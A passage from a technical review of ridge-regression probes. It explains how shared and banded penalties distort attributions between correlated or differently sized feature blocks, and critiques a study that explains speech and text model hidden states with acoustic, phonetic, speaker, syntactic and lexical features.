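Guo and colleagues controlled for the size of each feature group. In a ridge probe, group size also matters because the penalty moves weight between correlated features, with most of the weight going to blocks that have many overlapping columns. The penalty can therefore make a feature look important or unimportant.

### An irrelevant feature gains weight

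Suppose that two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9 and that the target equals the first. With plenty of samples, the ridge weights are

first feature: (λ/n + 0.19)/D

second feature: 0.9 × (λ/n)/D

where D = (1 + λ/n)² − 0.81. The last column of this table divides R² with the product measure, in its version for ridge:

| λ/n | First weight | Second weight | R² | Second feature's share of R² |
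|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.985 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.846 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.280 | 44% |

At λ/n = 0.1 the probe still predicts almost perfectly, but a fifth of its R² is attributed to the second feature, which has no effect on the target. That feature's weight peaks at 0.31, near λ/n = 0.44. At larger penalties both weights shrink, while the second feature's share of R² keeps growing.

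The weights change because ridge shrinks the two principal directions by different amounts. The features vary a lot along their sum (variance 1.9) and little along their difference (variance 0.1). The OLS weights (1, 0) consist of (0.5, 0.5) along the sum and (0.5, −0.5) along the difference. At λ/n = 0.1, ridge keeps 95% of the first part and 50% of the second, so the weights become 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725 and 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225. We can tell which feature drives the target only from their difference, which is the direction ridge shrinks most.

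The ratio of the second weight to the first is 0.9 × (λ/n)/(λ/n + 0.19). As λ grows, this ratio approaches 0.9, which is the ratio of the two features' covariances with the target. A heavily penalised probe therefore ranks features in nearly the same order as their individual correlations with the target.

Removing the penalty helps only if there are enough samples. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 samples, the OLS weight on the second feature has a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.19) ≈ 0.23. This is about as large as the weight ridge regression gives that feature with a penalty of 0.1 per sample.

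### Block size and units

At λ/n = 1, a single standardised feature keeps 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 of its weight. Ten copies of it have a variance of 10 along their common direction, so together they keep 10/11, or 0.91, of their combined weight. A hundred copies keep 0.99.

This advantage can reverse a ranking. If the irrelevant second feature appears as ten identical columns, the weights become:

| λ/n | First feature, one column | Second feature, ten columns in total |
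|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.664 | 0.299 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.647 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.425 |

The irrelevant block overtakes the feature that drives the target at λ/n ≈ 0.24, where R² is still 0.95.

A real embedding's advantage depends on how strongly its columns are correlated. If 100 standardised columns mostly repeat one property, the direction representing that property can have a variance close to 100. If the columns are uncorrelated, every direction has a variance of 1 and the block keeps no more of its weight than a single label does.

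A block of uncorrelated columns can also affect the label by raising the best shared penalty. Suppose a label with one column explains 0.2 of the target's variance, an embedding with 100 uncorrelated columns explains another 0.1, and there are 1,000 samples. The earlier formula for bias and scatter gives a best penalty per sample of about 0.0035 for the label and 0.7 for the embedding, whose columns each carry a weak signal. The best shared penalty is about 0.24, which is nearly 70 times the label's best value and about a third of the embedding's best value. The held-out R² is about 0.243 with the shared penalty, compared with 0.258 when each block has its own.

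As in any ridge fit, a block's units also affect how much the penalty shrinks its weights. Standardising removes this dependence, but an embedding with 100 standardised columns still has 100 times the total variance of a single label. Dividing each block by the square root of its number of columns equalises the totals, but it also makes the penalty on the embedding 100 times heavier, whether or not that suits the data. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* (Raghavan and Parra, 2025) gives correlation, sparsity and predictive power as further reasons why blocks need different penalties, and rescaling by size alone cannot account for all of these.

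### Banded ridge regression

Banded ridge regression gives each block b its own penalty λ_b and minimises

||Y − ΣX_bW_b||² + Σλ_b||W_b||²

where the sums run over blocks. The solution is W = (XᵀX + D)⁻¹XᵀY, in which the diagonal matrix D repeats each λ_b once for every column of its block.

Ordinary ridge software can fit this model if the researcher first divides each block b by √λ_b. Multiplying the block's weights by √λ_b then leaves the predictions unchanged and turns λ_b||W_b||² into a penalty of 1 on the new weights. The researcher joins the rescaled blocks, fits ridge with λ = 1, and divides each block's resulting weights by √λ_b to get the weights for the original columns. Choosing penalties for the blocks is therefore the same as choosing their relative scales. Papers differ in how they scale the blocks. Raghavan and Parra divide by λ itself, so their grid from 1 to 10,000 covers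 penalties from 1 to 100 million in the notation used here.

In the first example, the weights are (1, 0) if the first feature has no penalty and the second has any positive penalty. Such penalties are hard to find from data. A grid with k values per block has k^m combinations for m blocks, and Dupré la Tour and colleagues consider it impractical beyond three or four blocks. Factorising X once and reusing the result to try many penalties also fails, because changing the relative scales changes the principal directions.

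Random search, one of two other proposed searches, draws a set of positive shares γ_b that sum to 1 and sets each block's penalty to λ_b = μ/γ_b. For each draw, the problem is ordinary ridge on rescaled blocks, so one factorisation works for every value of μ and every output. Some draws spread the shares evenly and others concentrate them on a few blocks. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

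Gradient descent instead starts from one set of penalties and repeatedly adjusts their logarithms to lower the validation error. It works better with many blocks, but the computation it needs is proportional to the number of outputs. In tests with up to 22 blocks and about 70,000 to 85,000 voxels, random search was faster. Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend starting with random search, then using gradient descent to refine the penalties for the best-predicted outputs.

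Their solvers use the n by n matrix of dot products between samples, which suits brain data with more features than samples. An encoding probe for a network usually has more samples than features, so it is faster to compute FᵀF once per training fold and add a different penalty matrix D for each candidate.

Another approach estimates the penalties from the weights. In the Bayesian reading of ridge, each block can have its own prior variance for its weights. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) estimates these variances for groups of inputs in logistic regression and makes each group's penalty proportional to the inverse of its variance. Ignatiadis and Lolas (2020), in *σ-Ridge*, tune only the noise variance by cross-validation. Their method takes about as long as ordinary cross-validated ridge regression.

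Raghavan and Parra reduce the search by tuning one feature at a time in a fixed order and freezing each penalty before they add the next feature. With 15 candidate values and seven features, this takes 105 cross-validations instead of about 171 million. But the feature added first is credited with all the variance it shares with later ones. To measure each feature's unique contribution, they repeat the procedure with that feature last, which takes 735 cross-validations in total.

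### How it drops blocks

A very large penalty λ_b shrinks a block's weights almost to zero, so cross-validation can remove a block that doesn't help prediction. Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three blocks, repeated 100 times. When one block was part of another, banded ridge used only the larger one, while ordinary ridge divided the shared variance between them.

They also modelled 85,483 voxels from one person who watched short films, using 22 feature blocks and 3,572 training samples. To count the blocks in use, they computed product shares, set negative ones to zero, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. The effective number of blocks is then exp(−Σρ ln ρ), where ρ is a block's share. Two equal shares give 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. For voxels with a test R² above 0.05, they report:

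| | Ridge | Banded ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of blocks, 5th to 95th percentile | 2.4 to 10.3 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Share of the largest block | 20 to 90% | 30 to 100% |

Banded ridge also predicted the test scans better than ordinary ridge on all blocks or ridge on the best single block. Dupré la Tour and colleagues attribute the gain partly to selecting blocks. Better-scaled penalties on the remaining blocks would also help, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

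In another test, the blocks were seven layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. In the example voxels, ordinary ridge assigned some contribution to nearly every layer, while banded ridge used two or three. A common summary of a voxel is its average layer number, weighted by each layer's share of the contribution. If all seven shares were equal, this average would be 4, so ordinary ridge pulls it towards the middle of the network whatever the voxel responds to.

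The search needs to include penalties large enough to remove a block of nearly identical columns. With 100 such columns and 10,000 samples, shrinking the weight along their common direction to 1% of its unpenalized value takes λ/n ≈ 10,000, or λ ≈ 100 million. If the search selects a penalty at the upper end of a grid that reaches this far, the block is already gone, and widening the grid would change nothing.

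Feghhi and colleagues tried every combination of removed blocks before starting a random search of up to 1,000 draws. This procedure can still keep a block that helps on the validation data but lowers the test score, so they added a correction for that case.

Even when each block of features has its own penalty, a study still needs a control for block size. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, fitted banded ridge to recordings from electrodes in nine patients' brains. Their blocks ranged from a single column for the presence of speech to hidden states with more than 1,000 dimensions. The average correlation started at about 0.07 and rose by 0.012 to 0.014 when they added six interpretable blocks, which had 1,431 columns before dimensionality reduction. Adding hidden states of similar size from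 another layer or another speech network raised it by only 0.001 to 0.006, so the number of extra columns cannot account for most of the gain from the interpretable blocks.

### When a dropped block looks absent

Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues that predicted brain activity from the motion in films and the meaning of their scenes. Motion and meaning are correlated in natural films, so the semantic features alone predicted activity even in low-level visual areas, which could wrongly suggest that these areas represent meaning. Fitting both sets of features jointly with banded ridge regression prevented this error by selecting the motion features in these areas and dropping the semantic ones.

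When blocks overlap more, selection can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a target depends equally on two features with a correlation of 0.95, which together explain 0.200 of its variance. Either one alone explains 0.195. With 500 validation samples, the difference between these scores has a standard error of about 0.006, so cross-validation may well select a model that drops one feature. The variance decomposition would then attribute all the explained variance to the other.

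Cross-validation provides no basis for choosing between identical feature blocks. In simulations by Dupré la Tour and colleagues, banded ridge sometimes kept both copies and sometimes only one, while ordinary ridge always split the credit equally. They note that the banded ridge result can depend on the starting values of the gradient search or on how the random search draws its shares.

A zero share in a banded model means that the block was unnecessary for prediction given the other blocks. Before concluding that the property it represents is absent, a researcher should report the block's R² when fitted alone and check whether its share becomes nonzero when the overlapping block is removed. If the block with the zero share changes between resamples of the data, it is safer to merge the two blocks and report one contribution.

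### Stacking as an alternative

Lin and colleagues use stacked regressions, which take a weighted average of the predictions of separate fits. This avoids competition for weight inside a single ridge fit. They interpret each block's weight in the average as its importance for a voxel.

In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the first feature predicts the target perfectly and gets a weight of 1. For the two equally relevant features with a correlation of 0.95, the ideal weights are 0.5 each, but their predictions are so similar that each weight has a standard error of about 0.3 with 500 samples. Stacking can therefore also give most of the credit to one of two equal blocks.

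Stacked weights sum to 1 even when the blocks predict almost nothing, so they should be reported with the joint R². They also do not measure what a block adds beyond the others. Measuring that requires comparing fits with and without the block.

### Tuning again after each removal

The best penalty depends on which blocks are in the model. In the example with one label and a 100-column embedding, the best shared penalty per sample is 0.24 for the full model, 0.004 without the embedding and 0.9 without the label. These are the unique contributions under three procedures, with true values of 0.2 and 0.1:

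| Procedure | R² of the full model | Label | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared penalty, kept after removal | 0.243 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Shared penalty, tuned again | 0.243 | 0.190 | 0.044 |
| Separate penalties, tuned again | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.059 |

Keeping the old penalty makes the reduced model explain less variance than it could, which inflates the apparent contribution of the removed feature. Both contributions are therefore larger in the first row than in the second. Even with separate penalties, the embedding's contribution is well below its true value, because 1,000 samples are too few to estimate 100 weak weights accurately.

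The error can also make an irrelevant feature appear to contribute. With λ/n fixed at 1, the two features with a correlation of 0.9 reach an R² of 0.846, while the first alone reaches 0.75. The second therefore appears to contribute 0.096, although it has no information that the first lacks and only offsets part of the shrinkage. After the penalty is retuned, the first feature alone predicts perfectly and the second's apparent contribution disappears.

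### Contributions over a range of penalties

Several penalties usually predict about equally well, so a ranking of features should not depend on which of them the search selected. Raghavan and Parra warn that even minor details, such as the spacing of the candidate penalties, can change how banded ridge divides shared variance.

To check how much the blocks' shares depend on the penalty, a researcher can refit the full model at every penalty whose validation R² is within one standard error of the best, and plot each block's product share against λ. The order of the blocks should stay the same across these penalties, and each share should change by less than the gap to the next block. If each block has its own penalty, the researcher can multiply all the penalties by a common factor, then change each one alone by a factor of ten in both directions.

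When a block's share rises while R² falls, this suggests that the fit is crediting it with variance explained by a correlated block. In the first table, for example, the second feature's share rises from 0 to 44% as R² drops from 1 to 0.28. In the ten-column version, the ranking reverses at λ/n ≈ 0.24. If that value lies within the range of near-best penalties, the data do not support either order. In that case, comparing the joint R² with each block's score on its own is more informative than ranking the blocks.

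### When the competing features are built differently

A ranking can pass this check and still depend on how the researcher built the features. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, measured how much visual features add to a text description when predicting brain activity. The brain data came from two people who each viewed 10,000 photographs in a scanner. The visual features came from the image network DINOv2. The text features were vectors that the network MPNet produced from either short captions or longer spoken descriptions called narratives.

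They took care over the penalty and the size of the blocks. Each block had 256 columns and its own penalty, chosen for every voxel from all 324 combinations of 18 values per block. The visual block and the brain data stayed the same throughout, and only the text changed. These are the correlations with activity in place-selective regions for the first person, as fractions of the highest correlation that the noise allows:

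| Text | Average words | Text alone | Text and vision | Added by vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caption | 10 | 0.546 | 0.642 | 0.095 |
| Four captions joined | 42 | 0.606 | 0.659 | 0.053 |
| Full narrative | 41 | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
| Opening words of the narrative | 10 | 0.409 | 0.625 | 0.216 |

Vision adds something in every row, but whether it adds more to captions or to narratives depends on the number of captions. It adds 0.012 more to one caption than to a narrative, which suggests that narratives already contain more of what vision adds. It adds 0.031 less to four captions than to a narrative, which suggests the opposite. For the second person, the difference goes from +0.015 with one caption to −0.023 with four.

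Most of the reversal came from the text-only score. Moving from the narrative to four captions raised that score by 0.049 and the joint score by 0.018, so vision added less. Lengthening the captions shifted the difference in the same direction in all six regions, by 0.030 to 0.050. The difference changed sign only where narratives had been ahead, which was in the place-selective regions of both people and in the first person's primary visual cortex.

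Four captions also come from four writers and repeat the main content of the image, so length itself may not be the cause. To separate the length of the network's input from the amount of text, Nadolskis and colleagues drew ten random words from each narrative, computed a vector, and averaged the vectors from eight such draws. This closed 76 to 78% of the gap between a single draw and the full narrative, although each input was only ten words long. Averaging both reduces noise in the text vector and covers more of the narrative, and the test does not separate these two effects.

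They also replaced the content words with random words of the same type. In regions selective for faces and bodies, the difference between four captions and a narrative kept its sign and was on average at least as large as with the original texts. The original comparison therefore cannot show that captions describe the image's content better in those regions. Even the number of determiners (such as "the" and "a") in a narrative predicted activity in the place-selective regions with a correlation of 0.14 to 0.16.

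The evidence comes from two people and one pair of networks. On the 1,000 photographs that both people saw, the difference after matching length was smaller in the place-selective regions, and the second person's interval included zero. A similar reversal could still occur in encoding probes, where the syntactic features may come from one parser and the semantic features from a large embedding. Tuning the penalties adapts the regression to the columns it receives, but cannot correct for columns that measure a property poorly. Nadolskis and colleagues recommend matching obvious differences such as length, reporting the separate scores behind every difference, and repeating the comparison after building the competing features another way.

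## A complete example: features that explain the hidden states of speech and text models

Shen and colleagues combine most of the steps described so far. They predict hidden states from five feature blocks, search for a new penalty each time they remove a block, and measure the block's contribution by the rise in UV. Their blocks differ in size and in how fully they measure a property, so the problem that Nadolskis and colleagues describe applies here too.

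### Networks, features and samples

Three of the four main networks are versions of wav2vec2, which has 12 layers. The base version was trained without labels on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The second was trained further for speech recognition. Shen and colleagues trained the third themselves to identify speakers, using a 100-hour subset of LibriSpeech. The fourth network is the text model BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion words.

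The probe's inputs come in five blocks:

| Block | Content | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | pitch, loudness, formants (resonances of the vocal tract) and other measurements of a very short stretch of sound | 25 |
| Phonetics | estimated probability of each speech sound, or phone | one per phone |
| Speaker | a zero-or-one label for each person | about 250 |
| Syntax | part of speech, grammatical relation, depth of the word in the syntax tree, depth of the whole tree, word position, number of words | one per category, plus four numbers |
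| Lexicon | fastText word vector, the same in every sentence | 100 |

All the samples come from the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech. From each utterance, Shen and colleagues draw up to 15 non-silent frames for the speech networks and up to 10 tokens for BERT, which gives about 230,000 frames and 180,000 tokens. They give each frame the word-level features of the word spoken at that moment, so they don't need to average frames into words.

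For each layer, they fit the full probe on 80% of the samples and compute UV on the other 20%. They then refit it without one or two of the blocks. The candidate penalties are the nine powers of ten from 0.001 to 100,000.

### Speaker identity and speech sounds

The 94.5% accuracy for speakers and 70.3% for phones in the base version come from different layers. The decoding probes' balanced accuracy changes a great deal with depth:

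| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

Phones score higher than speakers in layers 5 to 9 and lower in all the others. Always guessing the most common speaker is right only 0.4% of the time, so even the lowest speaker score is far above chance.

In the encoding probe, removing acoustics raises UV more than removing the speaker labels at every layer, including layer 12, where speakers are easiest to decode. Removing phonetics also raises UV more than removing the speaker labels. A speaker label can only add one fixed vector to all of a person's frames. These vectors differ enough to tell about 250 people apart, but they are small compared with the changes from one frame to the next.

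Training on speech recognition further reduces the contribution of speaker labels. In the upper layers, phonetic features contribute more than in the base version, and acoustic features contribute less. This fits the task, since the transcript should be the same whoever is speaking.

In the version trained to identify speakers, the order reverses. From about layer 7, removing acoustics or phonetics hardly changes UV. In layers 9 to 12, the full probe's UV is very low, but it rises to nearly 1 when the speaker labels are removed. All frames of one speaker must therefore have nearly the same hidden state.

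Shen and colleagues' conclusion that these layers encode speaker identity almost exclusively is true of the variance, but their decoding probes still recover phones from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy. As in the earlier network with two hidden dimensions, a feature can be decodable and still explain almost none of the variance.

The reversal may also depend on the recordings. Shen and colleagues trained this network on the same 100 hours that they use for the probes, so it may have learned to group those particular utterances by speaker. They also tested a version that other researchers had trained to identify speakers in a different collection, VoxCeleb, and on LibriSpeech it looked much like the base version. Shen and colleagues suggest that the change of data or a different training procedure could explain this. Testing their own network on LibriSpeech recordings it had not seen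 in training would help to decide between these explanations.

### How much speaker and acoustics overlap

A rise in UV measures only a block's unique contribution, so it leaves out variance that speaker and acoustics share. To estimate the overlap, Shen and colleagues tried to identify the speaker from the other features. Accuracy was 6.1% from acoustics, 0.8% from phonetics and 7.1% from both. They conclude that the acoustics of such a short stretch of sound carry almost no information about the speaker.

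This check can miss a large overlap. Suppose 125 speakers all have the same high pitch and the other 125 all have the same low pitch. The speaker labels then predict pitch perfectly, but pitch identifies the right speaker only 1 time in 125 (0.8%). Predicting each acoustic measurement from the speaker labels would be a better test.

Removing both blocks together also shows how much variance they share. If UV rises by 0.10 without acoustics, by 0.03 without the speaker labels and by 0.15 without either, the shared variance is 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.02. Shen and colleagues plot the joint removals but do not calculate this value.

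### Syntax and word vectors

The second experiment tests whether syntax is decodable only because words predict it. In BERT and in the base and speech-recognition versions of wav2vec2, removing syntax always raises UV, though less than removing the word vectors does. Both effects are larger in BERT than in the speech networks. Training in speech recognition makes the hidden states somewhat harder to reconstruct overall, but it increases the contributions of both the word vectors and syntax.

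Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks encode syntactic information that lexical features cannot explain. Their results show that the syntax block explains something that the fastText vectors do not, but it is less certain that this is syntax, for two reasons.

Word vectors are an incomplete measure of word identity. Suppose that three equally common words have the one-dimensional vectors 1, 2 and 3, that the first and third are nouns and the second is a verb, and that a hidden dimension depends only on the word, with values 1, 0 and 1. A linear probe on the vectors explains none of the variance in the hidden dimension, because the values fall and then rise, but a probe on a noun label explains all of it. A part-of-speech label can therefore contribute lexical information that the vectors don't express linearly. In the study, fastText vectors predicted part of speech with 62.8% accuracy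 and grammatical relation with 41.7%, so the labels could add a good deal of such information. Giving each frequent word its own column would be a stricter control.

The block also includes word position and the number of words, which are hardly syntactic. Word vectors explain almost none of the variance in either (R² = 0.012 and 0.009, respectively), so whatever these two features contribute will look independent of the lexicon. BERT receives each token's position as part of its input, so position probably does contribute. Removing these two features while keeping the grammatical labels would show how much of the effect they cause.

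### Controls for the size and form of a block

Removing a block leaves the probe with fewer columns, which could itself change UV. Shen and colleagues therefore shuffled the block across samples instead, in the base and speaker-identification versions of wav2vec2. The resulting curves closely followed those for removal, which is unsurprising with so many samples. There are 184,000 training frames and 250 speaker columns, about 0.14% as many, so if the columns were useless, overfitting them would raise UV by only about 0.14% of its value.

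A block may rank high because it describes its property in more detail, which shuffling does not test. To test this, Shen and colleagues reduced the word vectors to their first principal components and refitted the probe on wav2vec2-base. With 25 components, the same as the number of acoustic columns, the lexicon kept about 57% of its contribution on average, and with 10 it kept about 29%.

Each of the first 10 components accounts for 2.9% of the contribution, each of the next 15 for about 1.9%, and each of the last 75 for about 0.6%, though the later components still add up to a large share. Shen and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the lexicon's contribution to its number of dimensions. But dropping components also discards information about words, so the test cannot separate the effect of the number of dimensions from the effect of their content. It does show that the lexicon's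 contribution depends on how many components are kept, and a longer word vector might raise it further.

The form of the phonetic features also affects the results. Shen and colleagues compared the phone probabilities with zero-or-one columns that mark only the most likely phone, and with a single column that numbers the phones. The single column did much worse in the encoding probe. If "p" is number 1, "s" number 2 and "a" number 3, a linear probe has to place its prediction for "s" exactly halfway between those for "p" and "a". The probabilities did better than the zero-or-one columns in both directions, because they also capture when a frame resembles more than one phone.

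The ten repeats with other random seeds cover only wav2vec2-base and BERT, and the shuffling test used a single seed.

### What the penalty can still do

The full probe has roughly 500 columns, or one for every 370 training frames, so overfitting adds only about 0.3% to the unexplained variance (UV) of an OLS fit. If the frames were independent, even the best penalty could lower a UV of 0.6 by no more than about 0.002. Frames from the same utterance are not independent, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

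The penalty still has to handle exactly collinear columns, because the phone probabilities, the part-of-speech labels and the grammatical relations each sum to one in every row, as the speaker labels do. Any small positive λ is enough and hardly changes the predictions.

Dropping one column per category would also remove the collinearity, but scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder* keeps every column by default. According to its documentation, dropping one can bias a penalised model. Without a column for speaker C, for example, the other speakers' weights measure how they differ from C, so the penalty pulls their predictions towards C's instead of towards a common average.

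A heavy penalty would affect the blocks unequally. With about 920 frames per speaker, 736 of them in training, and ignoring the other blocks, ridge multiplies the OLS speaker weights by

736/(736 + λ)

This is 0.88 at λ = 100, 0.42 at λ = 1,000 and 0.007 at λ = 100,000. A formant frequency measured in hertz, with a standard deviation of 200, has a sum of squares of about 7 billion and would keep nearly all its weight at any penalty on the grid. A word-vector column with a standard deviation of 0.1 would keep 65% at λ = 1,000. Shen and colleagues do not state whether they scale the columns, and they use one λ for all blocks.

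Cross-validation probably avoids such large penalties. If the speaker means account for 2% of the hidden states' variance and 60% is unexplained, the best λ for the speaker block is 0.6/0.02 = 30. With that penalty, the speaker weights keep 96% of their size and the speakers still explain nearly as much variance. The other blocks could raise the shared λ, but the speakers' contribution would fall by more than about 1.5% only if λ exceeded 100. The paper gives the grid of penalties but not the selected values, which are needed to confirm this.

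The penalty mattered much more in Guo and colleagues' brain study, which used about 6,700 semantic features but only about six hours of recordings. Allowing for correlations between the features, their effective dimension was about 1,200. Guo and colleagues searched penalties from 1 to 1,000,000 separately for each set of features.

### Frames from the same utterance

Shen and colleagues stratify the split by speaker, so every speaker appears in both the training and test sets. This is necessary because the encoding probe has no weight for a speaker absent from the training set. But they do not state whether all the frames of an utterance stay in the same set. If they assign frames at random, nearly every test frame comes from an utterance that also supplied training frames.

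The encoding probe gains little from this, because no column identifies the utterance. A speaker's weights average over at least 61 utterances (920 frames at no more than 15 each). Suppose 10% of the hidden states' variance is specific to the utterance. This part of the error is 0.1 × (1 − 1/61) when all 61 utterances appear in training, and 0.1 × (1 + 1/49) when the speaker's weights come from 49 utterances and the test uses others. The difference is about 0.004, and nearly all of it would be counted as a contribution of the speaker labels. That is negligible for most comparisons, but it is twice the width of the intervals from different seeds and could matter where the speaker effect is very small.

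The decoding probe is more vulnerable to confounds because it has 768 weights for each speaker and can use anything in the hidden states that distinguishes one recording from another. Some of its 94.5% accuracy may therefore come from differences between microphones or rooms.

A researcher repeating the study could remove both problems by holding out whole chapters while keeping other chapters by the same speaker for training. Guo and colleagues follow the same principle when they test on six or seven whole stories at a time.

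### How the scores are pooled

Shen and colleagues do not say how they pool UV over the hidden dimensions, and they link to no code that would show this. If they used scikit-learn's *RidgeCV* with its default settings, all 768 dimensions share one penalty and the score is the unweighted average of their R² values.

The same class can weight the dimensions differently when it selects λ. Its default leave-one-out search minimises the mean squared error, so dimensions with a large variance count most. With k-fold cross-validation, it maximises the plain average of R², so every dimension counts equally.

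### Comparing networks and comparing features

Shen and colleagues trust comparisons of one feature across networks more than rankings of different features. The base and speech-recognition versions of wav2vec2 have the same architecture, and the probes use the same frames and feature columns for both. A poor measure of syntax or a large lexicon block therefore affects both networks alike. Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis on HuBERT, another speech network, and on larger models with 24 layers. In every case, training in speech recognition changed the contributions in the same way as in the main experiment. The text models BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT also gave similar results.

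These comparisons still concern shares of variance. If phonetics accounts for 10 of a network's 100 units of variance and further training adds 900 units of speaker variance, the phonetic contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.01 although the phonetic part is unchanged. A decoding probe can help show whether phonetic detail was actually lost. In the speaker-identification version, phones also become harder to decode in the top layers, so the network probably loses some of that detail.

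Comparing BERT with wav2vec2 is less reliable than comparing two versions of wav2vec2. In wav2vec2, one word spans many frames, and the hidden state changes from frame to frame within the word. Word-level features cannot explain those changes, so the maximum share of variance they can explain is lower than in BERT, where a word has only one or a few tokens. This difference may partly account for the larger effects of syntax and lexicon in BERT.

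The evidence for ranking lexicon above syntax is weak. Neither block of features measures its property completely, and the lexicon block's contribution falls by over 40% when it has only 25 columns. Shen and colleagues advise caution about all such rankings for this reason.

The ranking of acoustics above speaker identity in the base version is probably more reliable. The speaker labels have a column for every speaker, so they already capture any fixed shift in a speaker's hidden states, and a better description of the speakers could not capture more of it. Better acoustic measurements could only increase the contribution of acoustics, apart from estimation error. The ranking could still change if the two blocks share a lot of variance and a different method of dividing that variance assigns most of it to the speaker labels.

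The results also cover only read audiobooks, and Shen and colleagues note that they may differ for spontaneous or noisy speech. Sampling single frames may underestimate structure that extends over a whole sentence. Ridge regression adds the blocks' effects, so it also misses effects that depend on a combination of blocks, such as the way a particular speaker pronounces a particular sound.
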